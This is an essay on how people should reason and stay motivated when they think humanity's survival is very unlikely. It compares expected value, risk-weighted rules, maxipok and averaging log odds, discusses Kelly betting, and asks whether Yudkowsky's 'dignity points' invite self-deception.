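The table applies these rules to one person's career. In the first two columns, the career raises humanity's chance of survival by one in a million. In the last column, it doubles that chance from one in a billion to two in a billion. Each entry is the number of lives one would have to save for certain to do as much good as the career, counting only people now alive. The threshold is Buffon's. Both cautious attitudes use the squared function, which the fourth row applies to humanity's chance of survival and the fifth row applies to the chance that this career makes the difference.

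| Rule | 5% chance of survival | 0.1% chance | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8 |
| Tail discounting | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0, except to break ties |
| Ignoring one's own small contribution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted utility | 800 | 16 | 0.00000002 |
| Aversion to making no difference | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.000000008 |

Only the risk-weighted answer changes when the chance of success falls from 5% to 0.1%. Someone who ignores her own small contribution, or who cannot bear to make no difference, has a reason to avoid every large shared effort, including those that will probably succeed. She therefore has no more reason to give up in a doomed world than in a hopeful one.

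Under tail discounting and risk-weighted utility, whether to keep pursuing a vast good does depend on how likely doom is. At a 5% chance of the good outcome, neither gives much reason to stop. At 0.1%, tail discounting still changes nothing, but under risk-weighted utility, a very cautious person who could save fifty people for certain by giving to malaria charities should do that instead. For a less cautious person, the switch would come at a lower probability, and Buchak's theory doesn't specify how cautious someone should be.

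If the chance of survival is one in a billion, nearly every consideration counts against the survival project. Expected value supports it only for someone who can double the chance alone, or who counts on an enormously long and safe future, which is the kind of reasoning that leads to positronium. But few people could justify such a low estimate once they allow for mistakes in their reasoning. If a person gives even a one-in-a-thousand probability to the true chance being 5%, her overall estimate is about 1 in 20,000. That is below Buffon's threshold and well above Condorcet's, so Buffon would tell her to ignore the chance and Condorcet would not. Neither man had extinction in mind when he chose his number.

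If she has allowed for error and still believes the chance is one in a billion, she can reasonably buy bed nets instead. She does not need a new goal, since she always valued saving children from malaria.

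## Does measuring progress in log odds change the goal?

Yudkowsky suggests comparing projects by how much each adds to humanity's log odds of survival. Whether this changes the goal depends on how the log odds are calculated, which his post leaves open. Someone could work out the overall chance of survival under each project and then convert it into log odds. Her goal would be the same as before, because a higher chance always has higher log odds. But if she instead converts each chance humanity might turn out to have into log odds and then averages the results, she has a different goal, which will sometimes lead her to choose a project that makes survival less likely.

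### A common unit for optimists and pessimists

Besides making tiny chances easier to read, log odds let people with very different expectations agree about how much a result matters. Christiano liked valuing actions by log odds for this reason, though he disagreed with most of the factual claims in Yudkowsky's post and disliked most of its wording. He imagined a research breakthrough that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The breakthrough is worth ten times as much to Christiano in percentage points, but in log odds it is worth 1.17 bits to him and 1.01 bits to Yudkowsky. They can therefore agree about the research while disagreeing about how much else has to go right.

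Another commenter described conditions in which this agreement would be exact. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its safety research is above some threshold *T*. Nobody can predict the quality exactly, but it follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, with centre *m* and spread *s*. The chance of passing the threshold is then 1/(1 + e^((*T* − *m*)/*s*)), and the natural logarithm of the odds is simply

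(*m* − *T*)/*s*.

Work that raises *m* by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log odds, whatever the threshold *T* is. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about *T* will therefore give the work the same score.

The result no longer holds when one person is unsure about *T*. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the threshold is low, so that humanity has a 50% chance, and that it is high, so that humanity has a 0.01% chance. A project that adds one bit in either case raises these chances to 66.7% and 0.02%. Her overall chance of survival rises from about 25% to 33.3%, a gain of only 0.58 bits. To find out how much the project helps, she has to average the probabilities and then convert the results to log odds, rather than average the bits from the two cases.

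### Where the two rankings disagree

The reason is the shape of the curve. With *L* = ln *p* − ln(1 − *p*), as before, the second derivative is

*L*″ = −1/*p*² + 1/(1 − *p*)² = (2*p* − 1) / (*p*²(1 − *p*)²).

This is negative when *p* is below 50% and positive when it is above. Below 50%, the curve of log odds against probability bends downwards, so gaining a percentage point raises log odds by less than losing one lowers them. Someone who averages log odds therefore dislikes uncertainty about humanity's chances when they are below 50% and likes it when they are above.

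A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared two plans. The first has an even chance of leaving humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. The second leaves it with a 0.5% chance for certain. The first plan gives humanity a higher overall chance of survival, 0.55%, but lower log odds on average.

The disagreement can be much larger than this. Suppose humanity now has a 0.01% chance of survival, and a team can either double it for certain or try something that has a 1% chance of raising it to 10% and otherwise changes nothing. With the gamble, humanity's overall chance is 1% × 10% + 99% × 0.01%, or about 0.11%, which is more than five times the 0.02% from doubling. But doubling is better when measured in log odds, because it adds one bit, while the gamble adds 10.1 bits one time in a hundred, for an average of 0.1.

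| Plan | Overall chance of survival | Log odds of the overall chance | Average of the possible log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 0.1% or 1% | 0.55% | −7.50 | −8.30 |
| 0.5% for certain | 0.50% | −7.64 | −7.64 |
| 1% chance of 10%, otherwise 0.01% | 0.11% | −9.83 | −13.19 |
| 0.02% for certain | 0.02% | −12.29 | −12.29 |

The second and third columns always rank plans in the same order, and the last column reverses the order in both pairs.

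To maximize the chance of survival, the team should take the gamble whenever it has more than about a 0.1% chance of paying off. To maximize average log odds, the team should take it only if that chance is above 9.9%. With a chance just below 9.9%, a team maximizing average log odds would refuse the gamble even though it makes survival almost fifty times as likely as the doubling does.

When the outlook is good, the error goes the other way. If humanity can choose between a 99.5% chance of survival and a gamble that is equally likely to give a 99% or a 99.9% chance, the gamble is slightly worse for survival (99.45% overall) but has higher average log odds.

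Another commenter pointed out that averaging log odds can lead pessimists who might be wrong to neglect the cases in which their work could help most. Suppose a researcher is 95% confident in a model that gives humanity a 0.1% chance of survival, and thinks the chance is 50% if the model is wrong. One project adds a bit only if the model is right, and another adds a bit only if it is wrong. By average log odds, the first project is worth 0.95 bits and the second 0.05. But if the model is right, a bit raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points, so the first project adds 0.095 points to the overall chance. If the model is wrong, a bit raises the chance by 16.7 points, so the second project adds 5% × 16.7, or 0.83 points, nearly nine times as much.

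### The charge of incoherence

The commenter who compared a certain 0.5% chance with an even chance of 0.1% or 1% called average log odds an incoherent objective, because the ranking depends on when the uncertainty is resolved. Suppose the uncertain plan relies on a method whose quality the team will learn next month. If the team scores the plan as a whole today, the plan has a 0.55% chance and beats the certain one. If the team instead averages the log odds of next month's two possible results, the plan loses, even though humanity is equally likely to survive in either case.

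Expected utility theory doesn't allow this. With only two final outcomes, the expected utility of a plan is

*p* × (utility of survival) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of extinction),

which is a straight line in *p*. No choice of the two utilities will bend it, so nobody who cares only about whether humanity survives can have a reason to prefer 0.5% to 0.55%. The number of stages should not matter either. Carlsmith's coin-flip argument in *On expected utility, part 2* relies on this when it treats several flips in a row as a single gamble.

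The same commenter noticed that someone who averages log odds may avoid learning things. Suppose humanity has a 0.55% chance of survival, and a test would reveal whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%, which are equally likely. The test changes nothing about the world, but it lowers her average score from −7.50 bits to −8.30. To avoid the test, she would accept a cut in humanity's chance from 0.55% to just above 0.32%, a loss of about two fifths.

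She might refuse the test even if it were useful. Suppose knowing the result would let her choose better plans, raising humanity's chance from 0.1% to 0.15% or from 1% to 1.5%, depending on the result. The test would increase humanity's overall chance by half, to 0.825%. But her average score after taking it would be −7.71 bits, still worse than the −7.50 she has without it, so she would rather not know. This is a serious fault in an objective for people trying to understand a new danger.

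She can also lose money if she changes her method of scoring. Suppose she holds the certain 0.5%. When no news is due, she scores plans as a whole, so she pays a dollar to exchange it for the uncertain plan. Somebody then schedules an announcement about which chance humanity really has. She now averages the possible log odds, so she pays another dollar to switch back. She is two dollars poorer and holds the plan she started with. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes someone who similarly pays a penny to trade in a circle and end up with the same slice of pizza. Trading in a circle like this is a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy, here keeping the original plan, would have been strictly better.

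But an agent can break the axioms of expected utility without being open to this kind of exploitation. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's concern which preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and do not deal with dominated strategies. Suppose somebody always scores her options by averaging humanity's possible log odds as they will stand on 31 December. She would never pay for the round trip, because an announcement on another date would not affect her scoring. Her preferences are consistent, but they are about the log odds on that date, so she would knowingly choose a lower chance of survival to get a higher average.

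Someone who averages log odds treats them as a final end. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes Yudkowsky's proposal as replacing a goal that is either 0 or 1 with one that can have any value from minus infinity to plus infinity. That description fits her, but not someone who uses log odds only to record the overall chance of survival. As one commenter put it, a person can measure her wealth in dollars without valuing each dollar equally.

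Her choice of date is also hard to defend. If she waited until humanity's fate was settled, the chance would be 0 or 1, the log odds would be minus or plus infinity, and the average would be undefined. She has to choose an earlier date, and she has no reason, if she cares about survival, to pick one over another. She must also decide which doubts to treat as part of humanity's chance and which as doubts about what that chance is. The original critic asked, for example, whether uncertainty about a mathematical fact should count differently from uncertainty about a quantum event. Someone who maximizes the overall probability of survival doesn't have to make this distinction, because she averages over all her doubts in the same way.

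### Betting a fraction of one's bankroll

A reply in the same thread defended log odds as a short-run guide by comparing it to gamblers betting a fraction of their money each time. The classic version is the Kelly criterion, which John Larry Kelly Jr. published in 1956. The gambler bets whatever fraction of her money maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth.

*The Kelly Criterion*, an introduction to the betting rule, starts with a gambler who has $100 and can bet 300 times on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If she stakes $1 on heads each time, she wins $60 on average. Under the Kelly criterion, she stakes a fifth of her money each time, and she ends with about $42,000 if exactly 180 flips land heads. Staking everything each time would give her the highest average wealth, but she would almost certainly end with nothing, because a single tails would lose it all.

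According to the reply, the same reasoning applies to log odds when people expect more chances to improve the odds by some factor, don't expect chances to gain a lump of probability all at once, and have enough time to reach the part of the curve where returns diminish. In that case, they should not risk everything on a 51% chance of doubling their position, because if they were ruined they would also lose all the later opportunities.

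For example, suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival if a team does nothing more. Each year, the team can take a careful step or a reckless one. The careful step always doubles the odds of survival. The reckless step has a 50% chance of multiplying the odds by five and a 50% chance of making extinction certain. It multiplies the odds by 2.5 on average, so it looks better when the chance of survival is low. The table shows the chance of survival if the team takes the same kind of step every year.

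| Years available | Careful every year | Reckless every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.79% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 0.1% |

A team that maximized average log odds would always be careful, since certain extinction has log odds of minus infinity. A team that maximized the chance of survival one year at a time would be reckless for the first three years, then careful once the odds were good enough. Over ten years, that team would have an 11.8% chance of saving humanity, while the careful team would have 50.6%, the best possible. So log odds can be the better guide from year to year even for people who care only about survival.

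The careful team does worse if it has one or three years. If it has five, the best plan is to be reckless two or three times, which gives a 4.2% chance of survival. A team that knows how long it has can work this out from the probability of survival at the end, without using log odds. The defence is therefore most useful to people who cannot plan that far ahead but have good reason to expect many more opportunities.

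A commenter on *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* points out that Kelly betting maximizes long-run growth, but that it maximizes expected utility only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth, however many bets she makes. A gambler who valued every dollar equally should stake everything on the 60% coin all 300 times, because the possible fortune is large enough to make up for the tiny chance of winning it. Survival is different because its probability cannot go above 100%. In the ten-year example, winning every reckless gamble would bring humanity's chance to 99.99%, but this would happen only one time in 1,024, so the prize is too small to justify the risk.

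A team without enough time to get near that limit is like the gambler who values every dollar equally. Suppose it starts with a one-in-a-million chance and has ten years. Ten careful steps would raise its chance to 0.10%, while six reckless steps and four careful ones would give it an overall chance of 0.31%. The advice to be careful is therefore weakest for the people with the worst odds, unless they also have more time to improve them.

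The usual argument for the Kelly criterion also assumes ordinary luck. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* illustrates this with 100 flips of a fair coin that triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails. The derivation assumes exactly 50 heads and 50 tails. In that case, the best stake is a quarter of one's money on each flip, which turns $100 into about $36,000. This assumption leaves out the very rare run of 100 heads, the only case in which someone who bets everything each time wins, and so the source of all their average winnings. A gambler may be happy to ignore that run, but in a probably doomed world ordinary luck leads to extinction, so people who care about survival have to consider the unusual runs of luck in which humanity survives.

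### Future gains and today's estimate

In the thread, another objection to the defence was that anyone who really expects to keep improving humanity's log odds should already believe that humanity's chance of survival is high. Under a rule called conservation of expected evidence, a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she expects to have later. If she expects her estimate to rise on average, she should raise it now.

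In the ten-year example, 0.1% is the chance of survival if the team does nothing more. A team that knows it will take ten careful steps should put humanity's overall chance at 50.6% today. It can record how much each step adds, but completing the steps won't change its estimate, because it already expected to take them.

The objection is awkward for a pessimist whose 0.1% is an overall estimate, because that estimate already includes everything she expects people to do. If she expects ten careful doublings, she must think the chance would be about one in a million without them. As the calculation above showed, some recklessness would then triple the overall chance, if a gamble that good were available. If she doesn't expect the doublings, she lacks the long series of opportunities that the defence requires.

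The objector conceded that someone who reasons from physical causes might not make this adjustment, because the argument for it is rather abstract. A team also has an ordinary reason to keep the two figures apart. To choose a project, it has to compare what happens if it acts with what happens if it doesn't, and counting the project's success in both cases would hide the benefit. But the team has to use one figure consistently, so it can't cite the low overall estimate to show that the situation is desperate and then use it as the starting point for improvements it already includes.

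The defender then distinguished short-run from long-run play, saying "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities." In the short run, people make improvements in log odds that build on one another, until the chance of survival is no longer close to zero. The emotional stance helps if it makes someone who looks only at the next step act as a good long-run planner would, which the defender noted depends on translating correctly between the two. On this account, survival is still the goal, and log odds are a working target for reaching it.

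Computer scientists use working targets like this. One comment in the thread mentions WalkSAT, a program for problems with many constraints, such as drawing up a timetable with no clashes. It changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of broken constraints, although the user wants a solution with none. Programmers who train an AI system to play a game may reward it for clearing levels or finding important items, even if they want it to finish the game. Such targets give feedback long before success is close, but they can mislead. A timetable with one clash may be impossible to repair without first creating several more, and WalkSAT sometimes makes random changes to escape such dead ends. People who count bits likewise need to be free to accept a plan with a lower score when it gives humanity a better overall chance.

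### Bostrom's rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed a simpler rule of thumb, known as maxipok. The rule is to maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. It uses the plain probability, so it favours 0.55% over 0.5% and the 1% gamble over the sure doubling. It gives no reason to avoid a free test, because finding out which chance humanity has doesn't change the average.

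Bostrom's rule also defines success differently, because an existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, even if people survive. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.3% chance of survival, made up of a 0.1% chance of an acceptable future and a 0.2% chance of permanent tyranny. Another plan gives it a 0.2% chance of survival with no risk of tyranny. Someone who counts only survival should choose the first plan, whether she uses probability or log odds. Bostrom's rule favours the second, which has twice the chance of an acceptable outcome.

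One reader asked why Yudkowsky had not simply used Bostrom's rule. Another replied that the proposal was Bostrom's rule with additions for very bad odds, mainly Yudkowsky's distrust of desperate schemes and his preference for general preparation, such as electing a president who reasons well. That would not solve the problem, but it would make a warning from leading scientists more likely to succeed, as Einstein's letter to Roosevelt did.

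These additions are about how to estimate probabilities, and they work just as well with Bostrom's rule. Someone who distrusts the 1% gamble can lower her estimate of its chance of paying off. If she thinks its supporters have exaggerated that chance more than tenfold, the sure doubling gives humanity the better chance of survival, and she can choose it without averaging log odds.

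## Is redefining success a form of self-deception?

Someone who aims to improve humanity's log odds of survival can succeed this year even if everybody dies in ten years. Some people find this suspicious. Duncan Sabien's 2023 LessWrong essay about living with the prospect of extinction, *a way to be okay*, advises people not to make victory depend on things they can't control. Logan, Sabien's spouse, commented that the idea "struck me as pretty self deceptive", at least on a quick reading, in large part because it involved changing one's victory conditions.

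The accusation of self-deception is hard to assess as it stands, because people normally deceive themselves about facts, and a goal is not a statement of fact.

### What self-deceivers do

Philosophers disagree about nearly every detail of self-deception, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description. A self-deceiver has a motive for believing something false, seems to believe it despite the evidence, and may behave as though she partly knows better. Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013) describes a businesswoman who sees signs that her business will fail but insists that things are picking up and takes out a loan.

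Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, lists four conditions that are together enough for someone to deceive herself into a belief:

- the belief is false;
- her wishes bias the way she treats the evidence;
- this biased treatment causes the belief;
- the evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

He illustrates the effect of wishes with an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine gave women a breast disease linked, in its advanced stages, to cancer. The women who consumed a lot of caffeine were the only readers with a reason to fear the claim. They found it less convincing than the women who consumed little, and much less convincing than the men did, although everyone had the same evidence. When Kunda described the danger as modest, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared.

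These women could have misled themselves without intending to. Mele suggests that they may have looked harder for flaws in the article, or read it less carefully. He also imagines Don, a scholar who decides, after a journal rejects his paper, that the referees missed a crucial point. Weeks later, when he is calmer, Don sees that they were right.

Other philosophers think that self-deceivers mislead themselves on purpose, much as a liar misleads somebody else. But it is hard to see how anyone could fall for a trick she knows she is playing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, Donald Davidson answers that a mind can hold two contradictory beliefs if it keeps them apart. Others answer that a self-deceiver can forget the trick over time. An official who has broken the law might destroy the records and write false diary entries, expecting to forget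 that she did so. A year later, she might read the diary and believe that she is innocent.

In *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, Lynch (2017) takes the middle position that people deceive themselves through intentional actions, but without intending the deception. The heavy coffee drinker who sets out to find a flaw in the article might be an example, if she thinks she is only being careful.

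### How a change of goal can hide a false belief

A tired runner may stop thinking about the finish and aim for the next lamppost. She hasn't deceived herself, because she knows where the race ends and why she picked the lamppost, and knowing this doesn't make the lamppost less useful. If she tried to trick herself into believing the race ended there, the trick would probably fail as soon as she noticed it.

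Yudkowsky's proposal is like the lamppost in this respect. He announced it publicly, said it was meant to help with motivation, and told his readers they would probably die anyway. People who adopt it on those terms are not intentionally deceiving themselves.

She may still come to hold false beliefs about what she is doing, such as that she is still trying to prevent extinction or that she searched hard before settling on her plan. A researcher who has given up might choose projects because they are pleasant and look serious, count each finished paper as a dignity point, ignore the signs that nobody will use her work, and tell her friends that she is fighting to the end. She would meet all four of Mele's conditions. Her false belief would be about herself, and it would remain false even if her estimate of humanity's chances were perfect.

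She doesn't have to secretly know that she has given up. Mele describes a woman who goes to law school because she thinks her parents would love her if she became a successful lawyer. The woman believes she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer, and she doesn't have to secretly know otherwise.

An experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky (1984), which Mele also discusses, shows how easily people can chase a sign of success without admitting it. They asked people to keep a forearm in cold water until they could no longer bear it, then told some that a higher tolerance after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart and others that a lower one was. On the second trial, people tended to shift their tolerance in the direction they had heard was healthy, and most denied having tried to. Keeping an arm in cold water longer doesn't make anyone's heart healthier. In the same way, a large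 and solemn research programme may be a sign of a civilisation with better prospects, but people can set one up without improving their own.

### The mother in the vault

Turner's 2022 essay makes the most vivid case against dignity points, though he writes about losing the intent to win rather than about self-deception. He accepts for the sake of argument that Yudkowsky is right about the odds, then imagines a person whose mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault. The person is not a burglar and will probably not get the door open in time. Turner thinks that telling people to pursue dignity is like telling this person to look for dignified plans, which would work if somebody had installed the door badly, and not to hope that the door will open.

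He objects that looking for dignified plans is different from looking for plans that get his mother out. He advises searching "only for plans which actually win," which he expects to turn up better plans, even by the standard of dignity. He can do this while remembering how unlikely he is to succeed.

In theory the two searches should give the same result, since Yudkowsky defines a dignified plan as one that improves the odds. Turner explains why they differ in practice using a distinction from Yudkowsky's own *Trying to Try* (2008), between setting out to flip a switch and setting out to try to flip it. No plan is certain to work, so even a person who means to flip the switch can only choose the plan most likely to do it. But she is not satisfied until the switch has flipped, whereas someone whose aim is to try is satisfied once she has a plan that might work.

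Yudkowsky thought that an AI planning its own planning should reach the same result with either aim, but that people would not. If all we want is to try, he wrote, "almost any effort will serve to convince us" that we have tried our hardest. A person who wants to try to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket. If she had only one dollar left after lunch, she can even say that she maximized her chance of success with the money she had, without asking whether she could have spent less on lunch. If anyone doubts that her plan was the best one, she can point to a worse one.

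He recommended asking what needs to be done instead of what one can do. What needs to be done might cost three times a person's life savings, and someone who started by asking what she could afford would never think of it.

This is awkward for Yudkowsky's 2022 position, because dignity points measure the probability of success, and his old essay had warned about making it the aim to maximize that probability. Turner quotes the essay for this reason. He thinks the earlier attitude was healthy and the later one is not, though he adds that he isn't trying to catch Yudkowsky in a contradiction.

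The danger is easiest to see when someone decides whether to keep looking for a better plan. Suppose the person outside the vault first thinks of telephoning the door's manufacturer, which would double the chance of a rescue from 0.1% to 0.2%. That is worth one bit, so someone who only wanted to earn some dignity could stop there. But another hour of thought might have a 20% chance of producing a plan with a 5% chance of success, such as breaking through the wall beside the door. Spending that hour would raise the overall chance of a rescue to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.2%, or 1.16%, nearly six times the chance from the telephone call alone.

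It would also add about two and a half bits. A person who wanted as many bits as possible would therefore keep thinking, just like a person who wanted the door open. This supports a reply by Ruby, who reviewed several essays on the subject in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025) and thinks the two searches differ only for people who are bad at making dignified plans. That may be so, but many people are bad at it in just the way *Trying to Try* predicts, and they won't notice because they have already succeeded by their own count.

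Refusing to settle for trying has its own risks. Nick Tarleton, a reader of *Trying to Try*, said that "I will do X" felt dishonest to him when he couldn't give success a high probability. Another reader answered that the body adapts to what the mind tells it, so a runner should tell herself that she is strong and fast. This may help on a ten-mile run, but somebody who thinks she has a one in a thousand chance of saving the world and tells herself that she will do it has replaced the easy goal of trying with a false belief. Turner avoids this because he thinks people can feel strong and determined without believing that the future is rosy.

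Stuart Armstrong, another reader, defended trying itself. When he was younger, he tried to become a historian and failed, then tried to become a mathematician and succeeded. He could have sacrificed his sleep and everything else to become a historian, but he thinks that would have been stupid because the goal didn't matter enough. His defence works for careers, where a person who fails at one can take up another, but it offers little comfort to somebody outside the vault.

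### Changing a goal or changing a belief

Yudkowsky's defenders see the reframing as protection against self-deception. People who cannot bear to work on something that will probably fail are tempted to believe that it will probably succeed. One defender, commenting on his post, said that "dignity" was only another way of referring to the probability of a good future, meant to guard against wishful thinking. A person who can find some satisfaction in raising that probability from 0.1% to 0.2% has less reason to pretend that it is 40%.

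*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* draws a comparison with soldiers in a hopeless battle, who do not start to believe that a miracle will save them but resolve to fight to their last breath. The writer admits that switching the goal from survival to dignity is like trying to try, but still thinks it is safer than holding a false belief.

A false belief does more damage than a changed goal. Suppose a researcher has good reason to give her alignment method a 1% chance of working, but talks herself into 50% so that she can bear to keep working. She then runs a test that a working method would pass 90% of the time and a faulty one 30% of the time, and her method passes. Starting from 50%, she arrives at 75%, and may tell an AI company that the method is safe to use. A colleague who worked for dignity points but kept the 1% estimate would arrive at about 3% and could warn the company,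 because her goal would not affect how she interpreted the test.

The colleague can still deceive herself. Once she gets her satisfaction from points, she has a motive to believe that she is earning them, and she is usually the only one judging whether a project raised humanity's chances from 0.10% to 0.11%, which is a matter of opinion. If outsiders tell her that her project is useless, she can decide, as Don did, that they have missed a crucial point. If a manager ignores her warning, she can remember giving it and forget what happened next. The change of goal has then distorted her beliefs, though only about her own work, and she can limit the damage by letting somebody else do the scoring.

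Something similar can happen over time. A person may adopt dignity points knowing that they are a proxy for survival, and four years later be collecting them out of habit. Unlike the official with the false diary, she never planned to forget, but she may be just as mistaken about what she is doing.

People who have stopped looking for better plans may feel much better than they did before, so they may not notice that the mindset has harmed them and would have no reason to complain. One reader of the short summary missed this in thinking that nobody needed to worry about the mindset because people who found it harmful would not use it.

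### Is hoping for outs a form of denial?

People who prefer Ladish's advice to play to one's outs have faced the opposite accusation. One of his readers thought the phrase involved some subtle denial and was a way of putting off an emotional adjustment to the bad news. Another preferred the language of dignity because people who have already faced their fear will handle the important moment better, if it comes. A reader who had gone through a period of mourning in 2017 thought both moods had their place, since grief had been necessary but was not something to feel hour by hour while working.

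Ruby is sympathetic to the complaint, and thinks Ladish's advice is mostly fine but can slide more easily into fantasy plans, partly because it encourages people to look for a complete route to victory. Justis Mills, who reviewed a draft, said a Magic player might bank on a 10% event followed by an independent 30% one, which is a complete plan with a 3% chance of working. Ruby doubts anyone can work out a robust complete plan for surviving AI, and thinks more plans should aim for modest improvements, such as understanding AI systems better or at least having talked to governments.

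Ruby also doubts that many people can stay motivated by success they think is very unlikely. Those who seem to manage it may have adopted the goal of playing to their outs as well as possible. Ruby regards this as the same thing as dignity points and sees nothing wrong with it. If Ruby is right, Ladish's followers may be the ones who are mistaken about their own goal, since they think they are aiming only at victory.

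Ruby agrees with much of Turner's essay but dislikes its mood, which feels to Ruby like denial, and suggests that people who share that mood take time to absorb their estimates before they start fighting. Ruby writes that Yudkowsky's approach, on the other hand, "basically works for me".

The charge of self-deception is weak. Turner assumes from the start that survival is very improbable, and says he will keep this in mind because reality is allowed to kill him, so his cheerful tone doesn't show that he believes something false. At most he might be avoiding painful feelings. Some philosophers call this escapism when it means not thinking about something one believes. Ruby discusses a clearer case, a writer called Sarah who knows AI may transform the world within a few years but spends most of her time living as though it won't. Sarah openly calls this a form of denial and recommends it. The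 philosopher Richard Holton would probably not call her self-deceived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a person who readily admits to ignoring unwelcome evidence is wilfully ignorant but not mistaken about herself. Ruby thinks it is healthy to put the fear aside for a picnic, but not to try to avoid it all the time.

When Ruby's wife had cancer, Ruby did many things so that, if she died, Ruby wouldn't look back and think of something that might have helped. She recovered, and was well five years later. Ruby isn't sure whether this was a pursuit of dignity, something closer to Turner's attitude, or neither. Avoiding regret worked as a goal because it meant doing whatever might help her. It would have worked less well for treatments Ruby had never heard of, since nobody regrets failing to try those, so a person guided by regret needs some other reason to keep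 looking for them.

### Testing a substitute

Self-deceivers usually think they have considered the matter carefully, and Mele later made this one of his conditions for self-deception. Introspection is therefore a weak check, and it is better to look at what a person does.

One test is what a group does when the substitute goal conflicts with the original one. Suppose a group has spent three years on a tool for detecting deception in AI systems. A rival team has a better tool, and could finish it sooner with the group's data and two of its engineers. Handing them over would raise the chance of survival from 0.10% to 0.12%, but the group would have to abandon its own tool, and nobody would remember its part in the work. If the group values its points as a stand-in for survival, it should hand them over and be glad of the extra quarter of a bit. If it refuses, it was working for something other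 than survival. Yudkowsky's remark that anyone who earns humanity one point dies with a hundred of their own makes refusal more tempting, because the group can easily feel that those hundred belong to whoever finishes the tool.

Nearly everyone will say they would hand over the data, so it is more informative to ask when they last dropped a project they were proud of because another would help more.

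A person should also be able to state the odds for the world and for her own project, and be willing to hear other people's estimates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student, Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results and hurries away when her teacher wants to talk about them. Somebody who calmly predicts extinction but never asks an outsider what her work contributes behaves like Ellen.

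Yudkowsky is candid about how he expects things to end, but his "0%" is less helpful than a more precise estimate would be. One reader could not tell whether he meant something like 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Without at least a rough figure, nobody can check whether a year's work has changed the odds.

The figure should be able to go up as well as down, because people can also deceive themselves into beliefs they don't want. A jealous husband may convince himself on very little evidence that his wife is having an affair. Mele explains such cases by how bad each possible mistake seems to the person. If the husband dreads looking like a fool, wrongly trusting his wife seems worse to him than wrongly suspecting her. A pessimist who has left a demanding job because the world is doomed, or who has become well known for saying so, may likewise have a lot to lose if she is wrong. She ought to be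 able to say what evidence would make her more hopeful.

The new target must also distinguish good plans from bad ones. The lottery player's target did not, since any use of her last dollar would have counted as trying. One reader of Ladish's post thought that dignity did this better than probability. When he estimates the chance that each of two plans will save the world, he gets 0% for both, but he may be able to sense that one is worth three units of dignity and the other four, and so choose the better plan. He said that his whole case depended on whether people are more sensitive to dignity than to small differences in probability.

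Nobody seems to have measured this, and the everyday meaning of "dignity" could mislead people. The same reader specified that dignity had to mean acting sanely and caring about survival, rather than avoiding a fuss or trying not to look strange. If the best way to get a hundred million people to hear a warning about AI were for several distinguished scientists to perform a very silly song, the song might be worth more bits than another open letter, but few people would feel it was more dignified. Anyone who uses the word as a guide should sometimes check it against an estimate of the odds, and should worry if it never leads her to do anything embarrassing or to stop doing something she enjoys.

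### A measure, a working target or a final end

If log odds are only a new measure, using them doesn't hide anything, because anyone can convert them back into a probability. But a person could still use the unit to flatter herself. She could call a gain of five bits a triumph even if it only raised humanity's chance of survival from one in a million to about 32 in a million. She should report the probability along with the bits gained.

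Dignity as a working target is no more deceptive than the runner's lamppost, provided the person remembers what it stands for. The critics' warning matters most here, because she can forget, or stop searching too early, without ever deciding to. Turner claimed only that dignity was a bad strategy for people like him, and Ruby, who finds that it works, may be a different sort of person. Someone who passes the tests can reasonably use it, but if she finds that she has stopped looking for better plans, she should take Turner's advice and think about the door.

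If dignity has become a final end, the person will fail the test of conflict, because she prefers a noble defeat to a slightly better chance of survival. Failing the test shows that her goal has changed, which she may openly admit. She deceives herself only if she still thinks she is doing all she can to save people. Whether she was right to change her goal is a separate question.

She might also be mistaken about what she has given up. Logan compared this to an example from Kierkegaard, in which a man loves a princess he can never marry. He stops loving her and tells himself that a rich brewer's widow is a match "fully as good and respectable". Sabien found this as unattractive as Logan did. He values things whether or not he can have them, and says he would still dearly like to live in his twelve-year-old body again. When he can't have something, he looks for another way to serve the deeper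 value behind it. In the same way, a man could marry the widow because he wanted company and still admit that he would have preferred the princess. Similarly, a person can decide to make humanity's last years brave and truthful without telling herself that this is as good as survival.

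## Do people work better towards a goal they expect to reach?

Dignity points are worth using only if people work better for them than for survival itself, and Ruby suspects that many people do. In a footnote to *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby recalls Yudkowsky claiming that most people, unlike him, cannot work hard on a plan they feel has less than a 70% chance of success. Ruby thinks Yudkowsky wrote this on Facebook or Twitter, and gives no evidence for the figure.

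The claim is about gut feeling, which may differ from the odds a person would state. Ruby fears that many people who put their chance of success at 3% keep going because they feel it is much higher. Aiming for dignity points might remove the need for this mismatch, because a plan could have a better than 70% chance of earning one. But relying on gut feeling also makes the claim hard to test, because a defender can always say that a pessimist who works hard must feel more hopeful than her stated odds suggest.

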